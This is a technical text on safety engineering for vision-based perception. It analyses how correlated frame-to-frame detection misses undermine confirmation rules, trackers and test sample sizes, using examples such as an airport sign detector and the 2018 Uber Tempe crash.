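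Coasting helps only with objects that the tracker has already confirmed. If the detector has never reported a pedestrian, there is no track to continue, however long the deletion rule would keep one. The same applies when an object comes into view late.

In the stopped-car example, the tracker still holds the car during nine of the 14 harmful misses. Suppose instead that the stopped car is hidden until it is 34.7 m away. At 40 km/h, the approaching car needs 21.6 m to stop with its hardest permitted braking, so it can travel 13.1 m before it must brake, which gives the system 11 frames to detect and confirm the stopped car. If the tracker requires three detections, nine misses in those 11 frames are enough to cause a crash. This failure would not appear in a test that starts with every object already tracked.

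### Estimating how far to trust the combined answer

Combining frames gives a better answer, but the system may also need to estimate how likely the combined answer is to be wrong. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied this for a network that recognises traffic signs. They used 1,307 image series from a German benchmark, each recorded as a car approached a sign, and added rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other disturbances based on historical weather data. They cut the test series to ten images each and combined the network's answers by majority vote, with the latest answer deciding ties.

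The network misclassified 7.89 per cent of single images. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image. Some of the improvement by the tenth image came from the sign growing larger as it got closer, which made single images easier to classify. Voting made no difference in the first two images, because when two answers conflict, the later one wins.

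If errors had been independent at the average rate, ten votes would have produced a wrong answer in fewer than one series in 1,000, according to the binomial sum. The observed rate was about one in 27. Rain or a dirty lens remained throughout a series, so the network tended to repeat its mistakes. Voting over time was still worthwhile because it removed almost a third of the errors without any new hardware.

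An uncertainty wrapper is a component outside the network that estimates the network's error probability. It uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about conditions such as rain or blur, to sort images into groups. For each group, engineers measure how often the network is wrong on images reserved for this test, then calculate an upper bound on its error rate. Groß and colleagues set these bounds at 99.9 per cent confidence.

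Their extended version estimates the error probability of the majority vote by adding four facts about the series so far:

- the share of earlier answers that agree with the current vote;
- the number of images seen;
- the number of different answers given;
- the total certainty of the answers that agree with the vote.

The researchers compared the wrapper with three simpler ways to combine the uncertainty of single images. Multiplying the uncertainties assumes that errors in different images are independent. Ten images with an uncertainty of 8 per cent each would then have a combined uncertainty of about one in 100 billion. In the experiment, this method was badly overconfident. Taking the lowest uncertainty in the series was better but still selected estimates that happened to be too low. Taking the highest was cautious enough but usually overstated the risk, which would make a vehicle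 slow down or stop too often.

The wrapper did best, with a mean squared difference of 0.036 between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, against 0.048 for taking the lowest uncertainty, 0.049 for multiplication and 0.059 for taking the highest uncertainty. In 65.9 per cent of cases, it could bound the error probability at 0.72 per cent. A planner could act normally in those cases and drive more cautiously in the rest. The wrapper needed only two of the four added facts, the share of agreeing answers and their total certainty, to get the best score.

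The 99.9 per cent confidence deserves some caution because the calibration data came from only 392 recorded series, each reused 28 times with different artificial conditions. They therefore contain less independent evidence than the same number of separately recorded images would. All test images also came from within the intended conditions. Even a bound of 0.72 per cent is 36 times the sign detector's budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, so the wrapper is more useful for deciding when to be careful than for proving that a system meets such a budget.

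### How the Tempe crash used up its frames

Piazzoni and colleagues compared their simulated tracking failures with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 m away, and tracked her until the crash, but did not correctly predict where she was going.

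| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |
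| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the object's classification changed, the system discarded its tracking history when predicting its path, so it could not work out that the object was moving sideways. The system could predict that an object newly classified as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It also did not by default predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crossing. It could predict this from observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did.

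A confirmation rule that counted reports of any object at that position would have confirmed her presence within the first second or so. Instead, the changing labels kept splitting those reports between object types. The system should not need a consistent label to determine whether something is in the road and where it is heading.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking. During the pause, the system was meant to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, and investigators found that she had been streaming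 a television show on her phone.

Uber's car travelled about 19 m during the pause, almost exactly the distance that the aircraft brake uses for its 12 frames. The designers of the aircraft brake subtracted reaction and braking distance first and gave the detector what was left, whereas Uber's pause came after the system had recognised the emergency and used up 19 of the last 22 m.

The system was designed to brake hard after the pause only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left before impact. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

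Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. The system capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only to about 35 mph. To stop in time, the car had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact. By then, the system had been detecting her for more than three seconds, so discarding her history did more harm than the pause.

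The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber later removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

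Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed, a car's stopping distance is less than a third of what it is at 45 mph, so the system can watch an object for longer before it has to brake.

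## Errors that persist from frame to frame

The aircraft brake's confirmation rule meets its safety budget because seven misses in 12 frames are very unlikely if misses are independent from frame to frame. But they are not independent when a branch hangs in front of a sign or the sign's paint has faded, because the cause of the first miss is still present in the twelfth frame.

### A floor under the failure rate

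Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of signs in every frame, and its misses on all other signs are independent. To keep the average miss rate at 10 per cent, it must miss the other signs in 9.1 per cent of frames. If $s$ is the share of persistently missed signs and $q$ is the miss rate on the rest, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = s + (1-s)\,B(q)$$

where $B(q)$ is the binomial probability of seven or more misses in 12 frames. At $q = 0.091$, $B(q)$ is $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$, so almost all of the total comes from $s$. The system fails to confirm about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and 200 times the $5 \times 10^{-5}$ calculated for independent misses.

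Lengthening the window to 24 frames and requiring 12 detections would cut the failure rate among ordinary signs from one in 37,000 to about one in 36 million. The overall rate would still be 1 per cent, because the detector misses the other signs in every frame. Even a rule that accepted a single detection would fail on them.

Ordinary signs already use up $5 \times 10^{-5}$ of the budget, which leaves $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for persistently missed signs, or about one sign in 6,700. To stay within the budget, an aircraft that encounters two signs per flight could meet a persistently missed one at most once in about 3,300 flights.

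The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the rule will work. A detector that misses 10 per cent of frames at random fails on one sign in 20,000. A detector that misses 1 per cent of frames, but always on the same signs, fails on one sign in 100, which is 200 times as often, even though its per-frame miss rate is a tenth as high.

The detector does recognise many hard signs in some frames. If it misses a certain sign in 60 per cent of frames, independently from one frame to the next, the 6-of-12 rule fails on that sign 67 per cent of the time. Doubling both numbers in the rule raises the failure rate to about 79 per cent, because a longer window makes it more likely that misses will outnumber detections. Requiring only three detections in 12 frames would cut the failure rate to 8 per cent but produce many more false confirmations.

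### Misses that come in runs

Other causes come and go during an encounter. Glare may hide a sign for half a second, or a passing vehicle may cover it. A two-state Markov chain is a simple model of the resulting misses. In each frame the detector either finds or misses the sign, and the probability of a miss depends only on whether it found the sign in the previous frame. Piazzoni and colleagues used such chains to generate the missed detections in their driving simulations.

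Suppose a miss is followed by another miss 80 per cent of the time, so that a run of misses lasts five frames on average. For the average miss rate to stay at 10 per cent, a detection must be followed by a miss 2.2 per cent of the time. The probability of missing the sign in all 12 frames is then

$$0.1 \times 0.8^{11} = 0.0086$$

If misses were independent, the probability would be one in a trillion. This sequence alone has a probability 43 times the budget, and the rule also fails on every other sequence with seven or more misses. Together, these sequences give a failure probability of 5.7 per cent, or about one sign in 17.

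| Pattern of misses (average rate 10%) | Failure of the 6-of-12 rule | Compared with the budget | Effect of more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | one quarter | large |
| 1% of signs always missed | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 50 times | none |
| 80% of misses followed by another | 5.7 × 10⁻² | about 290 times | slow |

More frames help here because every run of misses eventually ends. But the system would need well over 100 frames to meet the budget, and in that time the aircraft would travel more than 150 m, far more than the 19 m available for braking.

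Much weaker clustering would still push the failure probability over the budget. If a miss were followed by another 20 per cent of the time, twice the rate for independent misses, the failure probability would be about $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$, more than double the budget.

### What 12 frames are worth

Engineers often summarise clustering as an effective number of independent frames. In the Markov chain above, the correlation between neighbouring frames is $\rho = 0.80 - 0.022 = 0.78$, and between frames $j$ steps apart it is $\rho^j$. The effective number is

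$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\rho^{j}}$$

For $n = 12$ the denominator is 5.5, and $12/5.5$ is about two. The share of missed frames therefore varies from one encounter to the next about as much as it would with only two independent frames.

The same idea gives a rough correction for Bayesian updating. In the earlier example, each detection multiplied the odds that a sign exists by 18. Twelve detections would multiply the odds by about $10^{15}$ if the frames were independent, but by only about $18^2 = 324$ if they provide only as much evidence as two independent frames.

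However, the effective number of frames describes variation around the average, and a safety budget depends on rare extremes. When 1 per cent of signs are always missed, the same kind of calculation gives six effective frames, three times as many as for the Markov chain, even though no number of frames will ever meet the budget.

### Glitches and weak regions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, distinguish two kinds of error in their joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The first is an isolated glitch, where changing a single pixel might be enough to restore the right answer. The next frame is slightly different, so an error there is no more likely than usual. The second occurs when the network is working in a weak region, a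 part of its input space where it had little training data or where the task is intrinsically harder. The next frame probably lies in the same region, so the network is more likely to err again.

Trackers commonly rely on filters, such as the Kalman filter, whose standard analysis assumes that errors at different times are uncorrelated. This is roughly true of glitches but not of errors in weak regions.

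There is good evidence that glitches exist. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel change could alter a network's answer about 30 per cent of the time. That test placed a shrunken image inside a larger frame, a format absent from the networks' training data. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) used a more natural change, moving the edges of the picture by one pixel as if the camera had turned slightly. The label changed in 5.5 per cent of cases for ResNet-50, an older network, and in 2.4 per cent for DINOv2, a much larger model trained on a huge collection of images.

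But the same figures imply that most errors persist through small shifts in the image, so they are not glitches. DINOv2 was wrong on 15.9 per cent of the images, and a one-pixel shift changed only 2.4 per cent of its answers, so at least 85 per cent of its errors must have persisted. A nine-pixel shift changed 4.1 per cent of the answers, so about three-quarters of the errors persisted.

Classifiers and object detectors can also fail on video frames that look much like frames they get right. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Human reviewers discarded neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different. The study then tested 45 classifiers on the original frame and on whichever neighbour gave the worst result. On one of the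 two datasets, a strong classifier correctly identified 84.8 per cent of the original frames but only 70.2 per cent of the worst neighbours. Three object detectors lost 12 to 16 points of average precision, a standard score out of 100. In one example, a detector recognised a fox in one frame and called it a sheep in a nearby frame.

Shankar and colleagues rightly present these drops as evidence of fragility, but the drops are also evidence that errors persist from frame to frame. If the classifier's errors had been independent, at a rate of 15.2 per cent per frame, it would have got all of about 20 neighbouring frames right in only 4 per cent of videos. It did so in 70 per cent, so its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of videos. The published scores do not show how many frames it got wrong in each.

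Removing glitches can make a confirmation rule less effective. Shifman and Weiss propose a method that selects the same part of the scene before and after a small shift, so that the network usually receives an identical image. With DINOv2, the share of images whose label could be changed by some one-pixel shift fell from 6.6 to 1.3 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 84.1 to 82.7 per cent. That may be acceptable for a system that looks at one image, but a system that votes over 12 frames would usually do better with errors that change from frame to frame.

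### A stop sign in the rain

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, mainly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five detectors on the camera images throughout the approach. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's position, and partly hid the sign behind objects such as an ambulance or a tree. They required the five detectors' average confidence in the sign to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, the distance it needed to react and stop comfortably on a dry road.

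In many of the runs the detectors did this easily. But when a parked ambulance covered part of the sign in clear weather, their average confidence was still almost zero at 25.55 m and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m. The car covers the 12 m between those points in 0.9 seconds, or nine frames at ten frames a second. By the researchers' formula, braking alone takes 12.4 m, so the car would have had about a metre left to react. Heavy daytime rain combined with the ambulance delayed detection to between 11 and 12 m.

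Some failures were less steady. On a rainy night with the ambulance in place, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m, and reached 0.75 a metre later. With cloud, heavy rain, fog and a tree, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 m, then dropped and fluctuated until the car was about 8 m from the sign. A real approach can evidently include both a long stretch of failure and flickering around it, so neither the always-missed model nor the Markov chain will fit perfectly.

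Vassilev and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate poor performance, and the detectors were trained on general photographs rather than driving data. The results therefore show that ordinary obstructions and weather can cause errors that last for most of the available distance, but not how often a production system would fail this way. A near-zero average also means that all five detectors failed together, which matters for redundant designs.

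### Do requirements based on independence still hold?

Pai argues that the requirements for the sign detector remain valid even though successive images are correlated. The required numbers were chosen so that they meet the budget, so if engineers verify that the finished system meets them on realistic, correlated sequences, it also meets the budget.

Whether this works depends on which requirements the engineers verify. One requirement limits the miss rate per frame to 0.1. The detector that always misses 1 per cent of signs and never misses the others passes this test with a miss rate of 0.01, even on perfectly realistic sequences, but it still fails on 50 times as many signs as the budget allows. Using correlated data does not help if the engineers only compute an average over frames, because the average is the same however the misses are arranged.

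But Pai's list also includes a per-encounter requirement that the probability of failing to confirm a sign be below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. The same detector clearly fails this requirement. The argument therefore holds if engineers verify the per-encounter requirement directly, but then they no longer need the binomial sum to show that the system is safe. The per-frame limit is still useful as a design target and an easy early check, since a detector that misses 30 per cent of frames is unlikely to be good enough.

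Pai calls the derived requirements the tolerable worst case because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. That ordering is right, but the conclusion is harder to accept. A detector whose errors fall between random and consistent can have the permitted miss rate and still fail far more often than the binomial sum predicts.

Pai's limit on the share of misses in a 12-frame window could close part of the gap, but only if it applied to every window. A persistently missed sign would then violate the limit immediately.

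Verifying the per-encounter requirement means counting signs instead of images. A thousand images of one sign from one approach count as a single encounter. Repeated approaches to the same sign may not add much, since a sign half-hidden by a bush will be hard to recognize from every aircraft that taxis past it. A fleet could meet its average error budget while failing nearly every time on one taxiway.

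### Telling the tracker that misses persist

The standard tracking model treats every miss as independent evidence that an object has gone. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, changed this by giving each tracked object a yes-or-no property called detectability. An undetectable object is still there, but the detector temporarily cannot find it. The tracker estimates the probability that each object is detectable and updates it at every frame with a two-state Markov chain.

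Their example comes from KITTI, the set of driving recordings used in the stopped-car analysis. A lidar detector lost a distant car for three frames, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light. Suppose the tracker was 99.9 per cent sure of the car beforehand, and the detector normally misses 5 per cent of objects. If misses are independent, the probability that the car still exists after three of them is

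$$\frac{0.05^3 \times 0.999}{0.05^3 \times 0.999 + 0.001} = 0.11$$

The tracker would probably delete a car that was still on the road. Motro and Ghosh calculate a probability of 0.875 when the model includes detectability.

The difference comes from the second and third misses. In the example, detectability averages 95 per cent, and any departure from that average halves with each frame. A car detected a moment ago is 97.5 per cent likely to be detectable now, so the first miss has a probability of about 2.5 per cent. That miss indicates that the car, if it exists, has become undetectable. One frame later it has about a 47.5 per cent chance of being detectable, so the second miss has a probability of about 52.5 per cent, as does the third. Misses this likely are weak evidence that the car has gone. Multiplying the three probabilities and applying the same formula gives about 0.87.

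Motro and Ghosh also dealt with persistent false alarms. In another recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle for several frames. The detector gave each detection only a 15 per cent chance of being real, but in their simplified calculation, a tracker that treated four such detections as independent would calculate a 99.8 per cent probability that the vehicle existed. They instead track the suspicious object while estimating whether it is real.

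They tested the tracker on ten KITTI scenes containing 281 vehicles. The table gives its multiple-object tracking accuracy, a score that starts at 100 and loses points for missed vehicles, false detections and confused identities.

| Detector | Full tracker | Without detectability | Without tracking of false objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lidar network | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| Lightweight lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
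| Camera with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Accounting for detectability improved the score by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, while tracking false objects improved it by 5 to 14. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strong detector left few unexpected misses, partly because their tracker already allowed for vehicles hidden behind others. The score also counts every frame equally, so keeping track of one car through a dangerous three-frame gap in detections barely changes it, even if that prevents a crash. The small gain therefore does not show that detectability is unimportant for safety.

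Both additions have drawbacks. A tracker designed to allow for persistent misses will also take longer to drop a car that has turned off the road. To separate real objects from false ones, Motro and Ghosh assume that false objects rarely move and tend to disappear when the sensor views them from another angle. Movement is good evidence that a faint detection is a real vehicle. But a tracker that relies heavily on this assumption may be slow to confirm a stopped car, which is the most important obstacle to detect.

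### Looking from somewhere else

If an error is caused by the view, a different view may remove it. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, applied this idea to an indoor robot that looks for doors and written signs. They point out that a stationary robot viewing an unchanging scene should gain no new information after a handful of images. Its detector's outputs would be independent only if the robot had complete information about everything relevant in its surroundings, such as the lighting and what blocks the view, which it does not have.

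Their robot instead learns how strongly the detector's outputs from different positions are correlated. It uses this to estimate how much each possible viewpoint would reduce its uncertainty, and takes a detour when the expected benefit outweighs the extra travel. This approach improved detection compared with other methods, both in simulation and in trials with a real robot.

*Matisse* (2026), a system that chooses camera positions for building three-dimensional models, takes a simpler approach. It also adds up evidence as if views were independent, which can make it overconfident when views are nearly identical. To limit this, it avoids choosing positions close together and caps the evidence it can accumulate. These measures reduce double counting but do not model the correlation between views.

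A vehicle on a road or taxiway has much less freedom to choose its view. An aircraft must follow the taxiway, and the image of a sign mainly gets larger as the aircraft approaches. In the stop-sign simulations, the car's movement eventually gave the detectors a usable view past the ambulance, but too late for the car to stop comfortably.

Spacing frames further apart has a similar limit. In the Markov chain above, the correlation falls from 0.78 between neighbouring frames to 0.28 between frames five steps apart. But collecting 12 frames at that spacing would take 5.5 seconds, in which the aircraft travels about 85 m. Using every fifth frame from the original 1.2 seconds would save computing time but add no information. Slowing down is more useful because it leaves a longer distance in which to find the sign, and the view changes more over that distance. It does not help if the sign is faded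 or the lens is dirty.

### Separate requirements for hard conditions

An overall average miss rate can hide conditions in which the detector performs badly, so engineers can divide the operational design domain into conditions and set a limit for each. Suppose low sun affects 3 per cent of signs, and the detector misses those signs in 40 per cent of frames. Its overall miss rate can still be 10 per cent if it misses signs in 9.1 per cent of frames elsewhere. Assuming independence within each condition, the 6-of-12 rule fails on 16 per cent of low-sun signs. These failures alone contribute $0.03 \times 0.16 = 0.0047$ to the failure probability, or 24 times the budget. To meet the budget, the detector would need a miss rate of no more than about 21 per cent in low sun.

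Cima and colleagues recommend this kind of check, comparing average errors over subsets of the input space. Where errors are high, they would first improve the training data. If that fails, they would identify the region and deal with it in some other way, since more data will not fix every weak region. One of their examples is a helicopter that occupies a single pixel in a 12-megapixel image.

Salay and colleagues go further and allow a different formula for each condition when estimating the likelihood of harmful sequences from frame errors. A binomial sum might be adequate where random sensor noise causes the misses, while unusual vehicles might need a model in which the first miss makes all the others likely. This is more realistic than a single formula, but each formula needs its own evidence, and data is scarcest for rare conditions.

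Engineers can still only set limits for conditions they have thought of. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) therefore allow for cases where detection fails completely. Their robot uses a model that interprets images and text to recognise places it should avoid, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. They allow a total failure probability of 10 per cent per trip and reserve a third of it for contexts in which the model cannot make safe detections at all. For all other contexts, they use a deliberately low estimate of the detection probability, because a hazard that is hard to detect in one frame will probably be hard to detect in the next.

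The sign budget divides in the same way, with $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for signs the detector always misses and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for missing the others by chance. But reserving a share of the budget for persistent misses does not ensure that they stay within it. Ravichandran and colleagues assume the size of their reserve, and support the overall guarantee with simulations in which the robot avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 trials. Two failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 20 per cent. The aircraft would need a similar assumption, that the detector persistently misses no more than one sign in 6,700, and a test with a few dozen signs would be far too small to confirm it.

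## Measuring error rates and how errors cluster

Testers of the sign detector have to measure how often it misses a sign in a single image and how often the misses cluster enough to make the 6-of-12 rule fail. For both measurements, the number of separate approaches to a sign they record matters far more than the number of images.

### From images to approaches

Pai calculates how many test images engineers need to check the per-frame miss rate. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true average. If engineers accept a probability $\delta$ that the measured rate is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the number of independent images must be at least

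$$\eta = \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The measured miss rate may be at most 0.1, and the safety budget allows a miss rate of up to 0.124. Pai allows a measurement error of half the difference, so $\epsilon = 0.012$, and sets $\delta = 0.001$. These values require 26,393 images. Pai points out that this number is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution. The normal approximation would give about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 10 per cent.

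Images from the same approach are correlated, however. If every pair of the $m$ frames in an approach has the same correlation $\rho$, those frames are equivalent to $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. The denominator is called the design effect, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it from the variance of a sum. With 12 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the test needs $26{,}393 \times 6.5$, or about 172,000 frames, from about 14,300 approaches. A faster camera would hardly reduce the number of approaches, because with $\rho = 0.5$ even an unlimited number of frames per approach is equivalent to only two independent ones.

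Testers can estimate the design effect from their own recordings by dividing the observed variance in misses per approach by the variance expected if misses were independent. With a 10 per cent miss rate and 12 frames per approach, the expected variance is $12 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.08$. If the observed variance is 7.0, the design effect is $7.0/1.08$, or about 6.5.

The figure of 14,300 approaches is approximate, because the design effect describes variance, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. Engineers who want a guarantee can apply the inequality to whole approaches, because the share of frames missed in an approach always lies between 0 and 1. Then 26,393 independent approaches are enough, however strongly the frames within each one are correlated.

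A constant correlation between frames suits a faded sign, which stays faded throughout the approach. With glare, the correlation weakens as the frames get further apart in time, so a longer recording keeps adding information. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an approximation for this case. For the earlier Markov chain, in which 80 per cent of misses are followed by another, a long recording provides about as much information as one-eighth as many independent frames.

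Resampling whole recordings is another way to account for correlation between frames. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing recordings at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. Drawing single frames would treat nearly identical frames as independent evidence and make the intervals too narrow.

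### Testing the failure rate directly

Engineers can also skip the per-frame rate and count the approaches in which the system fails to confirm the sign. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ independent approaches is $(1-p)^N$. For a confidence of $1-\alpha$, this gives

$$N \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}$$

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply this rule to fatal car accidents. For the sign detector's budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and 95 per cent confidence, the rule requires about 15,000 approaches without a failure. That is only slightly more than the 14,300 needed to check the per-frame rate, and this test measures what the budget limits. However, the confidence is lower than Pai's 99.9 per cent, which would take about 34,500 approaches to match.

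A good system can easily fail such a test by bad luck. The table shows how many approaches testers need if they allow a few failures, and how often a system would pass if its true failure rate were $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the budget.

| Failures allowed | Approaches needed (95% confidence) | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |

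Testers have to choose the row before they start, because the confidence level no longer holds if they keep extending the test until the result is acceptable.

At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights. Approaches to the same sign are not independent. Suppose the testers approach each of 150 signs 100 times and find a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes at the same sign. The design effect is 10.9, so the 15,000 approaches give about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. Testing at more airports would improve the estimate more than repeating approaches to the same signs.

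Labelling is affordable at this scale. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it costs at least 0.775 euros per frame, assuming five minutes' work at about the German minimum wage of 2019. At that rate, 180,000 frames would cost about 140,000 euros. The direct test costs even less, because testers need to know only where each sign stands, which they can find on an airport map.

The same approach is impractical for a whole car. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that testers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show that perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. The frames would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. Even this estimate assumes that little correlation between errors remains after the car has driven 10 m, which they call an ad hoc assumption. In the stop-sign simulations, the parked ambulance disrupted detection over a longer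 distance than that.

### What to report besides recall

Recall is the share of objects that the detector finds, or one minus the miss rate. It does not measure whether the misses cluster, but testers can work that out from the recordings they used to calculate recall.

The simplest additional statistic is the probability of a miss given a miss in the previous frame. Suppose testers record 1,000 approaches of 12 frames, and the detector misses the sign in 1,200 of the 12,000 images. About 1,100 of these misses will have another frame after them in the same approach. If misses are independent, the detector will miss the sign in about 110 of the next frames. If it instead misses the sign in 880 of the 1,100, the conditional probability is 80 per cent, as in the earlier Markov chain.

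This statistic is not enough by itself. It is 18 per cent for the earlier detector that always misses 1 per cent of signs and misses the others at random. The rule fails more than 20 times as often with that detector as under a Markov chain, even though the chain's value is slightly higher, at 20 per cent.

Testers can tell the two cases apart by the distribution of run lengths. In that Markov chain, about one in 50 million runs of misses reaches 12 frames. The detector that always misses some signs produces about ten such runs in 1,000 approaches. These runs stop at 12 frames only because the approach ends, so testers should record them as cut short.

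Testers should also report the longest run of misses for each object, as *Following the Flow* (2026) does for small moving targets, and the share of objects that the system never detects in time. The time of the first detection is useful but can mislead. In a real test at 10 mph, Vassilev and colleagues found that the detectors' confidence in a stop sign was high at first, then fell while a person partly hid the sign. That run would have passed a test that recorded only the first detection. At 25 mph, the detectors all missed the sign at first and detected it late.

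Overall scores can hide similar differences between trackers. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados gave seven trackers the same lidar detections of pedestrians, recorded from a robot on a university campus. The trackers scored between 24 and 30 per cent on HOTA, a standard measure that combines detection with keeping track of identities. PedRefTrack and Fast-Poly were about two points apart. But when the detector lost a pedestrian for one second, PedRefTrack kept the pedestrian's identity and position correct throughout in 37 per cent of cases, while Fast-Poly did so in less than 1 per cent.

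After gaps of about half a second, Fast-Poly recognised pedestrians again in 79 per cent of cases when detections resumed. During the gaps, a planner would have had no pedestrian to avoid. The researchers had tuned every tracker to maximise HOTA, including how long it coasts where that was adjustable, and tuning for that score may have contributed to these dropouts. Their gap test counts only pedestrians whom the detector found both before and after the gap, so it doesn't measure how many people the detector never found.

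### When the average improves and the system gets worse

Testers need each of these statistics separately for different distances, light, weather and types of object. In the earlier example, 3 per cent of signs are in low sun, and the detector misses those in 40 per cent of frames and the others in 9.1 per cent. Suppose a new version changes these miss rates to 60 and 7 per cent. The average miss rate falls from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent, but the system fails about four times as often overall, because the 6-of-12 rule now fails on 67 per cent of low-sun signs instead of 16 per cent.

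Real detectors can have equally large weak regions. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, trained CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on the nuScenes driving dataset. Its average precision was 85 out of 100 for cars, 57 for trucks, 38 for trailers and 18 for construction vehicles. On an ordinary road, where most vehicles are cars, a single figure for all vehicles would mostly reflect performance on cars.

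Dividing the results by condition also leaves less evidence for each condition. If testers spread 15,000 approaches evenly over 60 combinations of light, weather and sign condition, each combination gets 250. No failures in 250 approaches shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.2 per cent, which is 60 times the budget. A full table of conditions is therefore better for finding weak regions than for proving that none exist. Testers can then record more approaches in any weak region they find.

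### Perception error models

Engineers can use these measurements to simulate the detector's errors. A perception error model takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene and removes or shifts some of them, as the real perception system might. The main advantage, according to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), is that engineers may not need costly photorealistic simulation if the errors have realistic distributions.

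Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted a model of perception errors to recorded drives. They replayed the 1,000 nuScenes scenes, each 20 seconds long, through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the human labels. They divided the area around the car into cells by 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings, then divided each cell into four levels of visibility. For every combination, they fitted a two-state Markov chain for detections and misses and a normal distribution for position errors. Where data was scarce, they drew on data from neighbouring cells.

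They then ran each of three sensor setups 500 times in each of three simulated situations. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the car with only a camera came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of runs, while the cars with lidar never did. The camera-only car failed to predict the collision because it located the pedestrian too inaccurately. It had detected the pedestrian about as often as the other cars, so recall alone would not have revealed the danger.

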